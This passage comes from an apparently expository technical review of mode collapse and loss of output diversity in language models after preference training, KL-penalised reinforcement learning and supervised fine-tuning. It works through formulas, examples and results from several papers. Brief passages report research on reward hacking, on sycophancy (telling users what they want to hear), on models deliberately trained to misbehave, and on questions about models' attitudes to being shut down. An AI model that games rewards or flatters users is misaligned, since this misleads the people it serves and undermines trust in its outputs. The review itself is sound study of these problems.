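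The three jokes from earlier have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In this example, a reward model scores them 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The effective number in the table is again the inverse of the collision probability.

| | First joke | Second joke | Third joke | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.6 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 2.7 |
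| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 2.8 |
| Optimum, β = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 1.0 |

At β = 0.1 the optimum is slightly more varied than the reference model, because the highest-scoring joke was the least common one. At β = 0.01 the other two jokes have almost no probability.

Korbak and colleagues took the formula to explain why penalised reinforcement learning preserves a model's variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further, presenting a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The argument is that π* gives some probability to every answer the reference model could give. That is correct, but a non-zero probability guarantees very little of the variety people would notice. The same is true of the last row of the table, where a user would have to ask thousands of times to hear the first joke.

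### Is reverse KL to blame?

Researchers often explain mode collapse after reinforcement learning by saying that reverse KL is mode-seeking. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), for instance, argues that existing methods are prone to collapse because they minimise reverse KL, and proposes approximating forward KL instead.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, challenge this explanation. The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. The curve must either sit on one peak or stretch across both, depending on the divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with a model that could set the probability of each outcome separately, and it matched both peaks under either divergence. If language models are similarly flexible, minimising reverse KL to π* should produce all of π*'s modes,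 and any missing modes must have been missing from π* itself.

It is less clear whether language models are that flexible. Zucchet and Linderman found that the direction of the divergence still matters in distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities. They distilled three Qwen3 teachers into a student with 0.6 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it for every teacher, whether the student or the teacher had written the training text, though they ran each combination only once. A small student may match its target less closely than a tuned model matches π*, so the result does not refute GX-Chen and colleagues, but it does show that matching a target in principle is different from matching it after a realistic amount of training.

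The label "mode-seeking" can mislead in other ways. Reverse KL includes a bonus for the model's own entropy, and in a simplified model Zucchet and Linderman found that this bonus can outweigh the pull towards modes. When the student had too many contexts to learn or the target was too diffuse, reverse KL left the student more varied than its teacher. Reverse KL can also do better than forward KL, the mode-covering objective, at preserving an old mode while a model learns a new one. In Lambert's illustration, forward KL stretches the model towards the new target and takes probability away from the old mode, whereas reverse KL moves the new mode into place and leaves the old one unchanged.

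### When the target itself is narrow

The main contribution of GX-Chen and colleagues is to show how narrow π* can be. They compare two answers by taking the ratio of their probabilities, which removes Z:

ln [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = ln [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β

Suppose that the reference model gives two answers equally often and one has a reward 0.1 higher. At β = 0.001, reportedly a commonly used value, the difference in log-probability is 0.1/0.001 = 100. This makes the higher-reward answer e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as probable. Reward models can easily produce gaps of 0.1 between answers that people like equally, for example because the raters whose choices trained them preferred familiar text.

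The figure shows the direction in which a small β pushes, but it doesn't predict how real models behave, because no training run gets near such a ratio. More training or a better algorithm would bring the model closer to repeating one answer.

If the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and the two answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model. This is usual in RLVR, where every correct answer earns a reward of 1. If one correct answer was 15 times as likely as another before training, it is still 15 times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of β.

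GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability. However, the optimum removes incorrect answers and keeps the correct ones in the same relative proportions as in the reference model. Whether this counts as mode collapse depends on whether the optimum is compared with the reference model or with the full set of valid answers.

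When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which answer wins. In one of their examples, the first answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, while the second has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of about −5.95. Setting their final probabilities equal gives

β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

Above that value, the more familiar answer is more probable at the optimum, and below it, the higher-reward answer is. In the simulation, the switch occurred between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted. Both answers remain common only within a fairly small range of β. By the same formula, the higher-reward answer is 1.8 times as probable as the other at β = 0.10 but about 10 billion times as probable at β = 0.01. With more than two good answers, usually no single β balances them all.

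Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one, KL(π_ref‖π), changes the optimum but does not guarantee variety. The optimum becomes β π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the three jokes at β = 0.01, the third joke gets 92% of the probability, down from 99.98% under the reverse penalty, which still leaves only 8% for the other two. As with the reverse penalty, answers with equal rewards keep their relative proportions from the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with the forward penalty is not the same as minimising forward KL to some fixed target, so the usual intuition about mode-covering need not apply.

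The revised version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), is more careful about the role of the divergence, stating that the choice of penalty determines both the shape of the target distribution and the divergence that training implicitly minimises. The direction of the KL can therefore matter, but blaming a mode-seeking divergence for every missing answer assumes that the target gave those answers meaningful probability.

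### Changing the target

If the problem is a narrow target, one can adjust the rewards to make it broader. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. It first sets a threshold τ for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, it picks as an anchor, z, the one that the reference model finds most probable. Answers below the threshold keep their rewards, while each good answer y gets a new one:

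new reward = R(z) + β [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

This adjustment adds more reward to answers that were less likely under the reference model. Putting the new reward into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y), so every good answer gets the same probability. The adjustment can be tiny. At β = 0.001, an answer that was 15 times less likely than the anchor needs 0.001 × ln 15, or about 0.0027, of extra reward.

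In the first test of MARA, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to produce either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs without MARA ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the format.

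They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts, using a reward model, and tested it on creative questions. The table compares RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without MARA. The test reward comes from a second reward model not used in training.

| Model | Test reward | Variety in wording | Variety in meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
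| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved the test reward and variety in wording, but it did not recover the variety in meaning that embeddings measure. The number of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25 for each model, so the gain with reverse KL could easily be chance. The gain with forward KL is more convincing. Ordinary training had hardly reduced the number of distinct answers here, which left little for MARA to restore.

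In a third test, a model that designs drug molecules found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules on average with MARA than with the method MARA modifies. Broader measures of structural variety stayed about the same.

MARA's target is also uneven across ideas. It gives each complete text the same probability, so an idea with a thousand good wordings gets a thousand times the probability of an idea with one. And because MARA adds the most reward to the least likely texts above the threshold, it could amplify strange outputs that the reward model has wrongly scored as good.

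In the experiment with 1 and 2, both numbers earned the same reward, so at the optimum they should have kept their original ratio. Unless the original model almost never said 2, the runs that gave only 1 had become narrower than the optimum. The runs that settled on 2 are even harder to explain, because the optimum never favours the originally less likely of two equally rewarded answers. Something must have happened during training that the formula for π* does not describe.

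### What happens before training finishes

Hubinger and colleagues had already noted this gap between theory and practice. They wrote that once a model finds a way to get high reward, it tends to stop exploring alternatives that may be equally good. That should not happen in the limit that Korbak and colleagues analysed.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, analyse one reason why it might happen anyway. They consider a model that has a separate adjustable score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Such a model can represent any target exactly, so forward and reverse KL should eventually lead to the same place. The two take different routes, however. With a learning rate η, one training step changes the log-probability of answer y as follows, apart from a constant that is the same for all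 answers:

forward KL: η [π*(y) − π(y)]

reverse KL: η π(y) [ln (π*(y)/π(y)) + KL(π‖π*)]

The forward update depends on how far an answer's probability is from its target. The reverse update also multiplies by π(y), the answer's current probability, so a good answer that the model already gives fairly often can gain probability faster than an equally good one it rarely gives.

Suppose the target is again 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, but the model starts at 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. It mostly gives the poor answer, and it gives one good answer four times as often as the other. With a learning rate of 1, the two rules produce the following probabilities.

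| | Good, more common at first | Poor | Good, rarer at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Forward KL, 3 steps | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Reverse KL, 3 steps | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Forward KL, 10 steps | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Reverse KL, 10 steps | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Target | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

After three steps, reverse KL has removed more probability from the poor answer, but it has put seven times as much probability on one good answer as on the other. Most of that imbalance is gone by the tenth step. A developer who stopped after three steps would see mode collapse relative to the target, even though the model could represent the target and was moving toward it.

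Tajwar and colleagues regard this behaviour as an advantage. They wanted to find which methods reach high reward most effectively, and moving probability quickly onto some of the good answers helps. They extend the argument to DPO, which lowers the probability of rejected responses, although it does not directly minimise reverse KL to π*. The freed probability goes disproportionately to the responses that were already most likely under the model. SFT trains only on preferred responses, so it lacks this downward push and is mode-covering.

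The theorem applies to a small set of answers with independent scores. In a language model, the same parameters affect every answer, so raising one answer's score changes the others. Tajwar and colleagues' experiments with language models focused on reward and likelihood, so they support the claim about speed better than any claim about how much variety is lost.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put the blame on reward maximisation itself. They leave out the KL penalty and follow the probabilities as a model with separate scores climbs smoothly towards higher expected reward. An answer's advantage, a(y), is its reward minus the model's current average reward. For any two answers,

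rate of change of ln [π(y₁)/π(y₂)] = π(y₁)a(y₁) − π(y₂)a(y₂)

If two answers have equal rewards, they have equal advantages. As long as both are better than average, the more common one gains faster, because the model produces and reinforces it more often. It then becomes even more common, which widens the gap further.

The effect can be large even when the good answers earn identical rewards. In an example with the same starting probabilities of 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05, the first and third answers are good and earn a reward of 1, while the second is poor and earns 0. One good answer is therefore four times as probable as the other at first. Solving the equation shows that this ratio reaches about 16 when the model answers well 90% of the time, and about 51 when it does so 99% of the time. At that point the favoured answer has 97% of the probability and the other good answer has 2%. With a KL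 penalty of any strength, the optimum would have kept the ratio at four.

Sinha and colleagues overstate the result in two ways. They describe the growth as exponential, but when rewards are equal it slows as the model improves, because good answers are then barely better than average. They also say that the equation holds regardless of KL regularisation as long as the objective remains expected return, but adding a KL penalty changes the objective, and the penalised objective has an optimum that preserves the ratio. The penalty eventually pulls the model back, but the pull is proportional to β, so when β is very small, a normal training run may end long before the penalty has much effect.

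This feedback loop fits the results of the experiment with 1 and 2 better than the formula for π* does. Most runs raised the probability of the number that was already more likely. In the others, a few chance samples early in training may have made 2 more likely than 1, and the same process would then have raised the probability of 2.

Sinha and colleagues break the loop by dividing each answer's reward by the answer's probability. A common answer then receives a smaller reward each time it appears, and training settles on probabilities proportional to the original rewards. They added this to GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. They estimate an answer's probability from how often it appears in the group. They tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles in which several hypotheses fit the evidence and researchers can list all the valid ones.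 The table shows the percentage of valid hypotheses that each trained model found with the same number of samples.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Boolean and DNA interactions | 9.5 | 60.7 |

Both versions included a KL penalty, so the penalty alone was not enough to preserve variety in these tasks. The gains are much larger than MARA's in chat, but the tasks are much better suited to the method because a program can check whether two causal graphs are the same and count how often each appears. Sampled stories would normally all have different text, so each would receive the same adjustment even if they all had the same plot. Using the method for open-ended writing would first require deciding which answers count as the same.

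## Bias and variance in a model's answers

Statisticians split the error of an estimate into bias, the error that remains after averaging over many attempts, and variance, which measures how far single attempts scatter around that average. A base model's answers to a question have high variance, so it is wrong in many different ways. Tuning makes the answers agree, which helps if the shared answer is right and hurts if it is wrong.

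Versions of this idea appeared in the first arguments about mode collapse. Conjecture's post described text-davinci-002's fixation on particular completions as "biases" and argued that the model had not merely lost variance. Its ranking of random numbers, for example, seemed unrelated to davinci's. Paul Christiano replied that tuning might mostly teach a model to stick to the answers it already gives at temperature 0. If so, tuning removes variance without changing the model's preferred answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. The number rankings don't show which account is correct, because text-davinci-002 descended from code-davinci-002 and may have inherited its ranking from that model.

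Researchers use "bias" and "variance" in three senses, depending on what they repeat. Some sample many answers from one fixed model, some train a model many times on fresh data, and some ask how much depends on which response happens to be paired with each training prompt. Variance can be high in one sense and low in another. When it is high between training runs, each resulting model tends to give less varied answers.

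### Repeated answers from one model

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether AI systems fail by making the same mistake consistently or by making different ones each time. They kept each model fixed, put the same question to it many times and divided its error into bias and variance. One version of their calculation uses the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's answer and the correct one. Write the correct answer as a list y, with 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Write each sampled answer f in the same way, and let p be the average of all the sampled answers. Then

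average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − p‖² + average of ‖f − p‖²

The left side is the error, and the terms on the right are the squared bias and the variance. When every f is a single chosen option, p is the model's probability for each option. The error is then twice the chance of a wrong answer, and the variance is 1 − Σp², or one minus the collision probability (the chance that two independent samples match). A fixed model therefore has lower variance exactly when it repeats itself more.

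The table shows what happens when tuning sharpens a model's answers to a question with three options, of which A is correct.

| | Probabilities of A, B, C | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Variance as share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours A, before | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.245 | 0.555 | 0.80 | 69% |
| Favours A, after | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.096 | 0.10 | 96% |
| Favours B, before | 0.35, 0.50, 0.15 | 0.695 | 0.605 | 1.30 | 47% |
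| Favours B, after | 0.04, 0.95, 0.01 | 1.824 | 0.096 | 1.92 | 5% |

Variance falls to the same low value in both cases. The model that already favoured the right answer improves from 60% correct to 95%. The model that favoured a wrong answer was right about a third of the time by chance and is now almost never right.

Hägele and colleagues based their main results on cross-entropy, which splits in a similar way:

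average cross-entropy = KL(y‖f̄) + average of KL(f̄‖f)

Here each f is a list of probabilities, and f̄ is their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one. Suppose a model choosing between two options gives the right one a probability of 0.8 on one attempt and 0.2 on the next. Then f̄ is 0.5 for each option. The bias term is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the variance term is 0.22. Their sum, 0.92, is the average cross-entropy.

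Averaging answers also reduces variance. Averaging ten answers from the model that favours B into one set of probabilities cuts the variance to a tenth, leaves the bias unchanged and lowers the error from 1.30 to 0.76. Hägele and colleagues saw this decline when they averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. Averaging does better than sharpening here because it can spread probability over several options, whereas a sharpened model's answers concentrate on one.

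The Brier score also supports the advice that an unsure model should always say "probably". In Christiano's version of the example, text-davinci-002 is 80% sure that a statement is true. If such statements are true 80% of the time, a model that samples "yes" and "no" has an average error of 0.64. Always saying "yes" lowers the error to 0.40, and always saying "probably", taken to mean 80%, lowers it to 0.32. Christiano expected that text-davinci-002 was not capable enough to say "probably" and would just say "yes" every time. It would then be right more often than the sampling model, but a user could no longer detect its uncertainty by asking twice. Christiano also listed cases where variance is useful, such as taking a majority vote or letting a user choose among several answers.

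### How longer reasoning affects errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included multiple-choice exams in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's attitudes to matters such as being shut down. They drew at least 30 answers to each question. On the exams, they drew three answers with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so their variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance in sampling. Their main measure, which they call error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error.

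The most consistent finding was that the share of variance rises as models reason for longer or take more actions. Because models reason longer on harder questions, Hägele and colleagues also controlled for difficulty by splitting the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half still had the higher share of variance, although its accuracy was about the same.

Model size had less regular effects. Among the Qwen3 models, the variance share fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the results were noisy. In a separate experiment, small transformers learned to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Larger transformers reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim at the right point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

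Critics objected to both the ratio and its name. A model that almost never errs scores high if its few errors are random, while a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores zero, making it perfectly "coherent". The table above shows the same problem. Sharpening the model that favours A removes more than four fifths of its variance, yet the ratio rises from 69% to 96% because the bias shrinks even faster. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues explain that the ratio describes what errors look like, not how often they occur. This fairly answers the complaint about the name, but it also means the ratio cannot show whether a model's answers have become more or less varied.

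Some critics added that harder tasks produce more random slips, so a rising share of variance is unsurprising. Comparing attempts at the same question partly addresses this objection, but the longer attempts may still have been the ones where something went wrong early on.

The study compared tuned models only with one another, not with their base versions, so it does not test whether instruction tuning reduces variance while increasing bias.

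### Confident errors before and after tuning

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions, many about obscure people and things. They measured each model's confidence in its greedy answer as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and counted an answer as confident at 0.95 or above. The last column is calculated from their counts.

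| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Confident errors, base → tuned | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

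Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, but confident correct answers became only 1.7 to 3.6 times as common, so high confidence became a less reliable sign that an answer was right.

The fall in accuracy matters for Christiano's suggestion. Sharpening every next-token distribution in the same way does not change which token is most probable, so it does not change the greedy answer. Accuracy under greedy decoding fell by 8 to 11 points, so something other than sharpening must have changed the models' greedy answers.

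Part of the change may have come from the prompts. The base models' prompts contained a few example questions and answers, while the tuned models' prompts used a chat format. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on three pairs of base and tuned models, giving both the same plain prompts. The tuned models still made confident errors 4 to 14 times as often as the base models. The researchers conclude that the effect comes mostly from the models' weights rather than the chat format, but their counts only partly support this. With plain prompts, about half of the extra confident errors remained for Mistral 7B, a third for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama 3 8B. The two causes are also hard to separate, because a chat format has this effect only because tuning taught the model to respond to it. The exact multiples deserve little weight, since the increase for Qwen3-8B was 35-fold in the main comparison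 and tenfold in this one.

Huang and colleagues also drew ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error. The tuned models repeated the same wrong answer in 68.4% of cases. That is close to what one would expect from how the questions were chosen, because a model that gives nearly all the probability to one answer will usually repeat it. Better evidence of the harm from tuning comes from a test that tries to detect errors from how much a model's answers differ in meaning. The test scored 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on tuned ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so tuning nearly eliminated disagreement between answers as a useful warning of error.

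Huang and colleagues did not formally calculate bias or variance, but for some questions their results fit the pattern in the lower half of the earlier table and also show a rise in systematic error.

Tuning can also introduce errors that consistently go in one direction. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) covers seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a suggestion in the prompt that a particular answer is correct. Four of the five base models changed their answers to follow the cue only 0.2% to 4% as often as their tuned versions did. According to the paper, tuning may have changed how models use context more generally, so base models may follow the cues less often partly because they make less use of the prompt overall.

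Agreement between answers can itself be a training goal. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that train a model to give similar outputs across related prompts or repeated samples, using 108 models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task) and the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. But they increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Whether making answers agree helps evidently depends on what the model was already inclined to say.

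### Repeated training runs

Variance has its more traditional meaning in the work of Skobelev and colleagues, who imagine training a model many times, each time with fresh data and a new random start. Let p be the target's distribution over the next token in some context and q the distribution that a trained model gives there. Write C for collision probability and b for the average of q over all runs minus p. Then

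average of C(q) − C(p) = variance + Σb² + 2Σpb

The variance term is the variance of each token's probability between runs, summed over tokens. The formula follows because the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. The average of q is p + b, and squaring it and summing over tokens gives Σp² + Σb² + 2Σpb, where Σp² is C(p).

The variance is never negative, so random differences between runs push individual models towards collapse. Suppose the target is a fair coin, half the runs produce a model that outputs heads 70% of the time, and the other half produce one that outputs heads 30% of the time. The models are exactly right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.58, against 0.50 for the coin. The increase occurs because each model has learned an accidental preference, even though the models have no preference in common.

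The last term, 2Σpb, is positive when training gives too much probability to tokens the target already favours, and negative when it gives them too little. If the target gives heads a probability of 0.8 and every training run produces a model that gives it 0.5, the variance is zero, Σb² is 0.18 and the last term is −0.36. The total is −0.18, and the negative sign indicates over-dispersion.

To measure the three terms, Skobelev and colleagues invented two languages whose exact probabilities they knew. For each language, they trained 100 small transformers at each of 100 dataset sizes. In one setting, the transformers started from random weights, which spread probability widely over the vocabulary. They were over-dispersed after training on the smallest datasets, but at most sizes they repeated tokens more than the language did. In the other setting, the researchers first trained the transformers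 to favour 32 common tokens, which raised their collision probability to about five times the language's. Even then, the last term never accounted for more than 31% of the remaining gap. Variance and squared bias, both signs of too little data, accounted for the rest.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's variety can be from its target's:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The proof treats two independent answers as a single draw from a joint distribution, which doubles the KL. It then applies Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two distributions can be for a given KL. This is the forward KL, which cross-entropy training reduces. In the example with three jokes, the target's collision probability is 0.38. A model with a forward KL of 0.01 nats has a collision probability of at most 0.48, so its effective number of jokes is at least 2.1, compared with 2.6 for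 the target.

The guarantee is weak for long answers because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 1 nat over a hundred tokens, and the bound then allows any collision probability.

### Tests on surveys and programs

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers from three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question, and the researchers compared the model's probabilities with that group's actual answers. These are the median collision ratios for the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American adults.

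| Model | Before fine-tuning | Highest ratio during the experiment | With all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 |

The middle column covers fine-tuning runs of every size. Qwen3.5-2B started with almost exactly the right amount of variety, lost more than half of its effective choices after fine-tuning on a small dataset, and recovered them with a larger one. When fine-tuned on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models came within 10% of the human level of variety on all three surveys.

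A model can have the same collision probability as a population and still give different answers. For example, a model that answers yes 90% of the time has the same collision probability as a population that answers no 90% of the time. But the models' distributions also moved towards the human ones. Before fine-tuning, the median share of probability that would have to move to match people's answers was 32% to 76%, depending on the model and survey. Afterwards it was 6% to 11%. The improvement in variety also held when the models were compared only with respondents whose answers were kept out of training.

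The programming experiment used CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to coding problems. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem, and the researchers measured similarity by how many edits would turn one program's syntax tree into another's. Before fine-tuning, both Gemma models wrote less varied programs than the human programmers did, while both Qwen models wrote more varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models towards the human level of variety.

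This is some of the clearest evidence that tuned models can be over-dispersed. However, the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may come from programs that don't work.

The experiments show that, given enough data, SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model beyond its target. Ordinary instruction tuning may still reduce variety, because its demonstrations are not a representative sample of how people would answer. For preference training, Skobelev and colleagues attribute part of the gap to imperfect training and part to the objective, whose optimum may itself be more repetitive than people are. More data can reduce only the first part.

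### One response per training prompt

SFT data usually pairs each prompt with a single response. If a prompt has several good answers, chance may decide which one the model sees, and Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, named the problem accordingly. They studied what happens when developers keep several responses per prompt. With N prompts and K randomly chosen responses to each, the variance of the average training loss is

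V_prompt / N + V_response / (N × K)

V_prompt measures how much the expected loss varies between prompts, and V_response measures how much the loss varies between responses to the same prompt. Sampling more responses to each prompt reduces only the V_response term. Once that term is small, a developer gains more from adding new prompts.

For a fixed budget, the best number of responses per prompt is the square root of (V_response/V_prompt) × (cost of a prompt/cost of a response). If a prompt costs ten times as much as a response, the formula gives about three responses for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, but only one for Nectar, a set of dialogues. Amin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four datasets with either one or two random responses per prompt. The second response reduced the loss on held-out answers by 10.1% for CodeContests and 1.8% for Nectar.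 The reductions for the other two datasets, 2.6% and 1.3%, were roughly in line with the formula, though four datasets are a weak test.

More responses also mean more training examples, which could explain part of the gain. One of the paper's experiments helps clarify this, using items with four rewordings of the prompt and four valid responses.

| Training data per item | Loss on held-out answers |
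|---|---|
| One prompt, one response | 1.691 |
| One prompt, four responses | 1.622 |
| Four rewordings, each with a different response | 1.616 |
| Four rewordings, each with a near-duplicate response | 1.630 |

Amin and colleagues emphasise that four rewordings of a prompt with different responses work as well as four responses to one prompt. This may explain why large datasets full of similar prompts need only one response for each. But four rewordings with nearly identical responses produced almost 90% of the improvement from four different responses to one prompt. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore seems to have come from having more examples, and only a little from having more varied ones.

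### Choosing responses by reward

Developers often generate many candidate responses and keep those with the highest reward. This makes the training data more consistent, but it also changes what the model learns to imitate. Suppose a reward model scores the third of the same three jokes, which has a probability of 0.2, slightly higher than the other two. If a developer draws one joke per prompt, the third makes up 20% of the training data. If the developer draws four and keeps the best, it makes up 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. With sixteen candidates, it makes up 97%.

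The training data now have almost no variance, but they no longer represent the original distribution. Collecting more prompts does not help, because the model then learns the narrow distribution more accurately. Drawing more candidates makes the problem worse. Amin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases where one kind of answer dominates the highest rewards. Random selection does not have this bias, although with few responses per prompt it will miss some good answers by chance.

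In a simulation used to check the argument, three kinds of answer were equally common and the reward favoured the middle one. Selection by reward neglected the other two and eventually produced training updates that pointed away from the direction that would have improved the model's fit to all three.

Amin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained on real data, a set of general instructions with 64 candidate responses per prompt. Selecting responses by reward gave the highest reward, the least variety and a poorer fit to held-out answers than random selection, which gave the best fit. Selecting for both quality and variety came closest to covering the meanings of the held-out answers.

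Selection of this kind may have affected text-davinci-002, since OpenAI trained it partly on model outputs that raters had given the top score. Whether that is a fault depends on the developer's aim. A developer who wants the single best answer has reason to select by reward, and in that case the loss of variety is intended.

### When many answers are good

Bias is defined relative to a target, such as the correct answer to an exam question, and many requests have no target. When Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options from their questions about a model's attitudes, they had no correct answer from which to measure bias, so they could measure only how much the answers varied.

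When only one good answer is marked correct, every other good answer counts as an error. Suppose three jokes are equally funny and a researcher marks the first as correct. A model that tells all three equally often then has a Brier error of 1.33, while a model that always tells the first has an error of 0.

In some tasks, a player needs variance to do well. In the hide-and-seek game that West and Potts used, a player who picks one of seven places at random has a variance of 1 − 1/7, or 0.86, which is also the chance of escaping an opponent who searches one place. A player who always hides in the same place has no variance and loses every round. One critic of Hägele and colleagues pointed out that an ideal player who randomises on purpose would look highly incoherent by their measure.

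The right target for such tasks is a whole distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which models were asked to produce answers in stated proportions, with 200 requests for each target. The measure was total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for the answers to match the target. In all three families tested, the tuned model was further from the target than its base model, by 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.26 for Mistral 7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B. The public description of Mistral's tuning mentions SFT but not RLHF, so preference training may not be necessary for the effect.

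The base models were also unreliable, and all three failed on both five-option targets. But further training does not necessarily make a model less reliable. A version of Qwen2.5 pretrained on trillions more tokens, without instructions, had an average distance of 0.17, slightly better than the original base model's 0.20 and much better than the instruction-tuned version's 0.54.

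## How demonstrations and ratings narrow the target

Cross-entropy training pulls a model towards its training data, and penalised reinforcement learning pulls it towards π*. If the demonstrations are alike, or the ratings favour one kind of answer, a model can become repetitive by fitting its target well.

### Demonstrations with little variety

SFT uses the same mode-covering loss as pretraining, but on a much smaller and less varied sample of text. Suppose a base model tells the three jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a developer fine-tunes it on demonstrations from another model, which tells them with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. If the fine-tuned model matches the second model exactly, the forward KL between them is zero, but the effective number of jokes falls from 2.6 to 1.5. If the dataset contains only 20 demonstrations, the third joke also has a 36% chance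 of never appearing in it.

Instruction datasets often come from a single source. Stanford researchers built the widely used Alpaca dataset by having text-davinci-003 generate roughly 52,000 instructions and responses. Skobelev and colleagues cite studies in which repeated training on model-written text removed the rarest parts of the original distribution. In their own experiments, supervised fine-tuning restored variety because the demonstrations were a large sample of human answers.

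*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) proposes two reasons why SFT narrows output. One is ignorance, in which a model trained on a small dataset learns the dominant patterns and neglects the rare ones. The other is forgetting, in which fine-tuning erodes the varied knowledge gained in pretraining. Zucchet and Linderman found that cross-entropy leaves a model slightly more spread out than its data. This does not rule out ignorance, because their finding concerns average entropy, and a model can have the right average while neglecting particular rare answers.

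### A loss that favours rare tokens

Klypa and Cherednichenko designed a replacement for cross-entropy, called TOFU (for "tempered focal"), to counter both problems. Against ignorance, it weights each training token according to p, the probability that the model already gives it:

g(p) = (1 − p)³ − 3p(1 − p)² ln p

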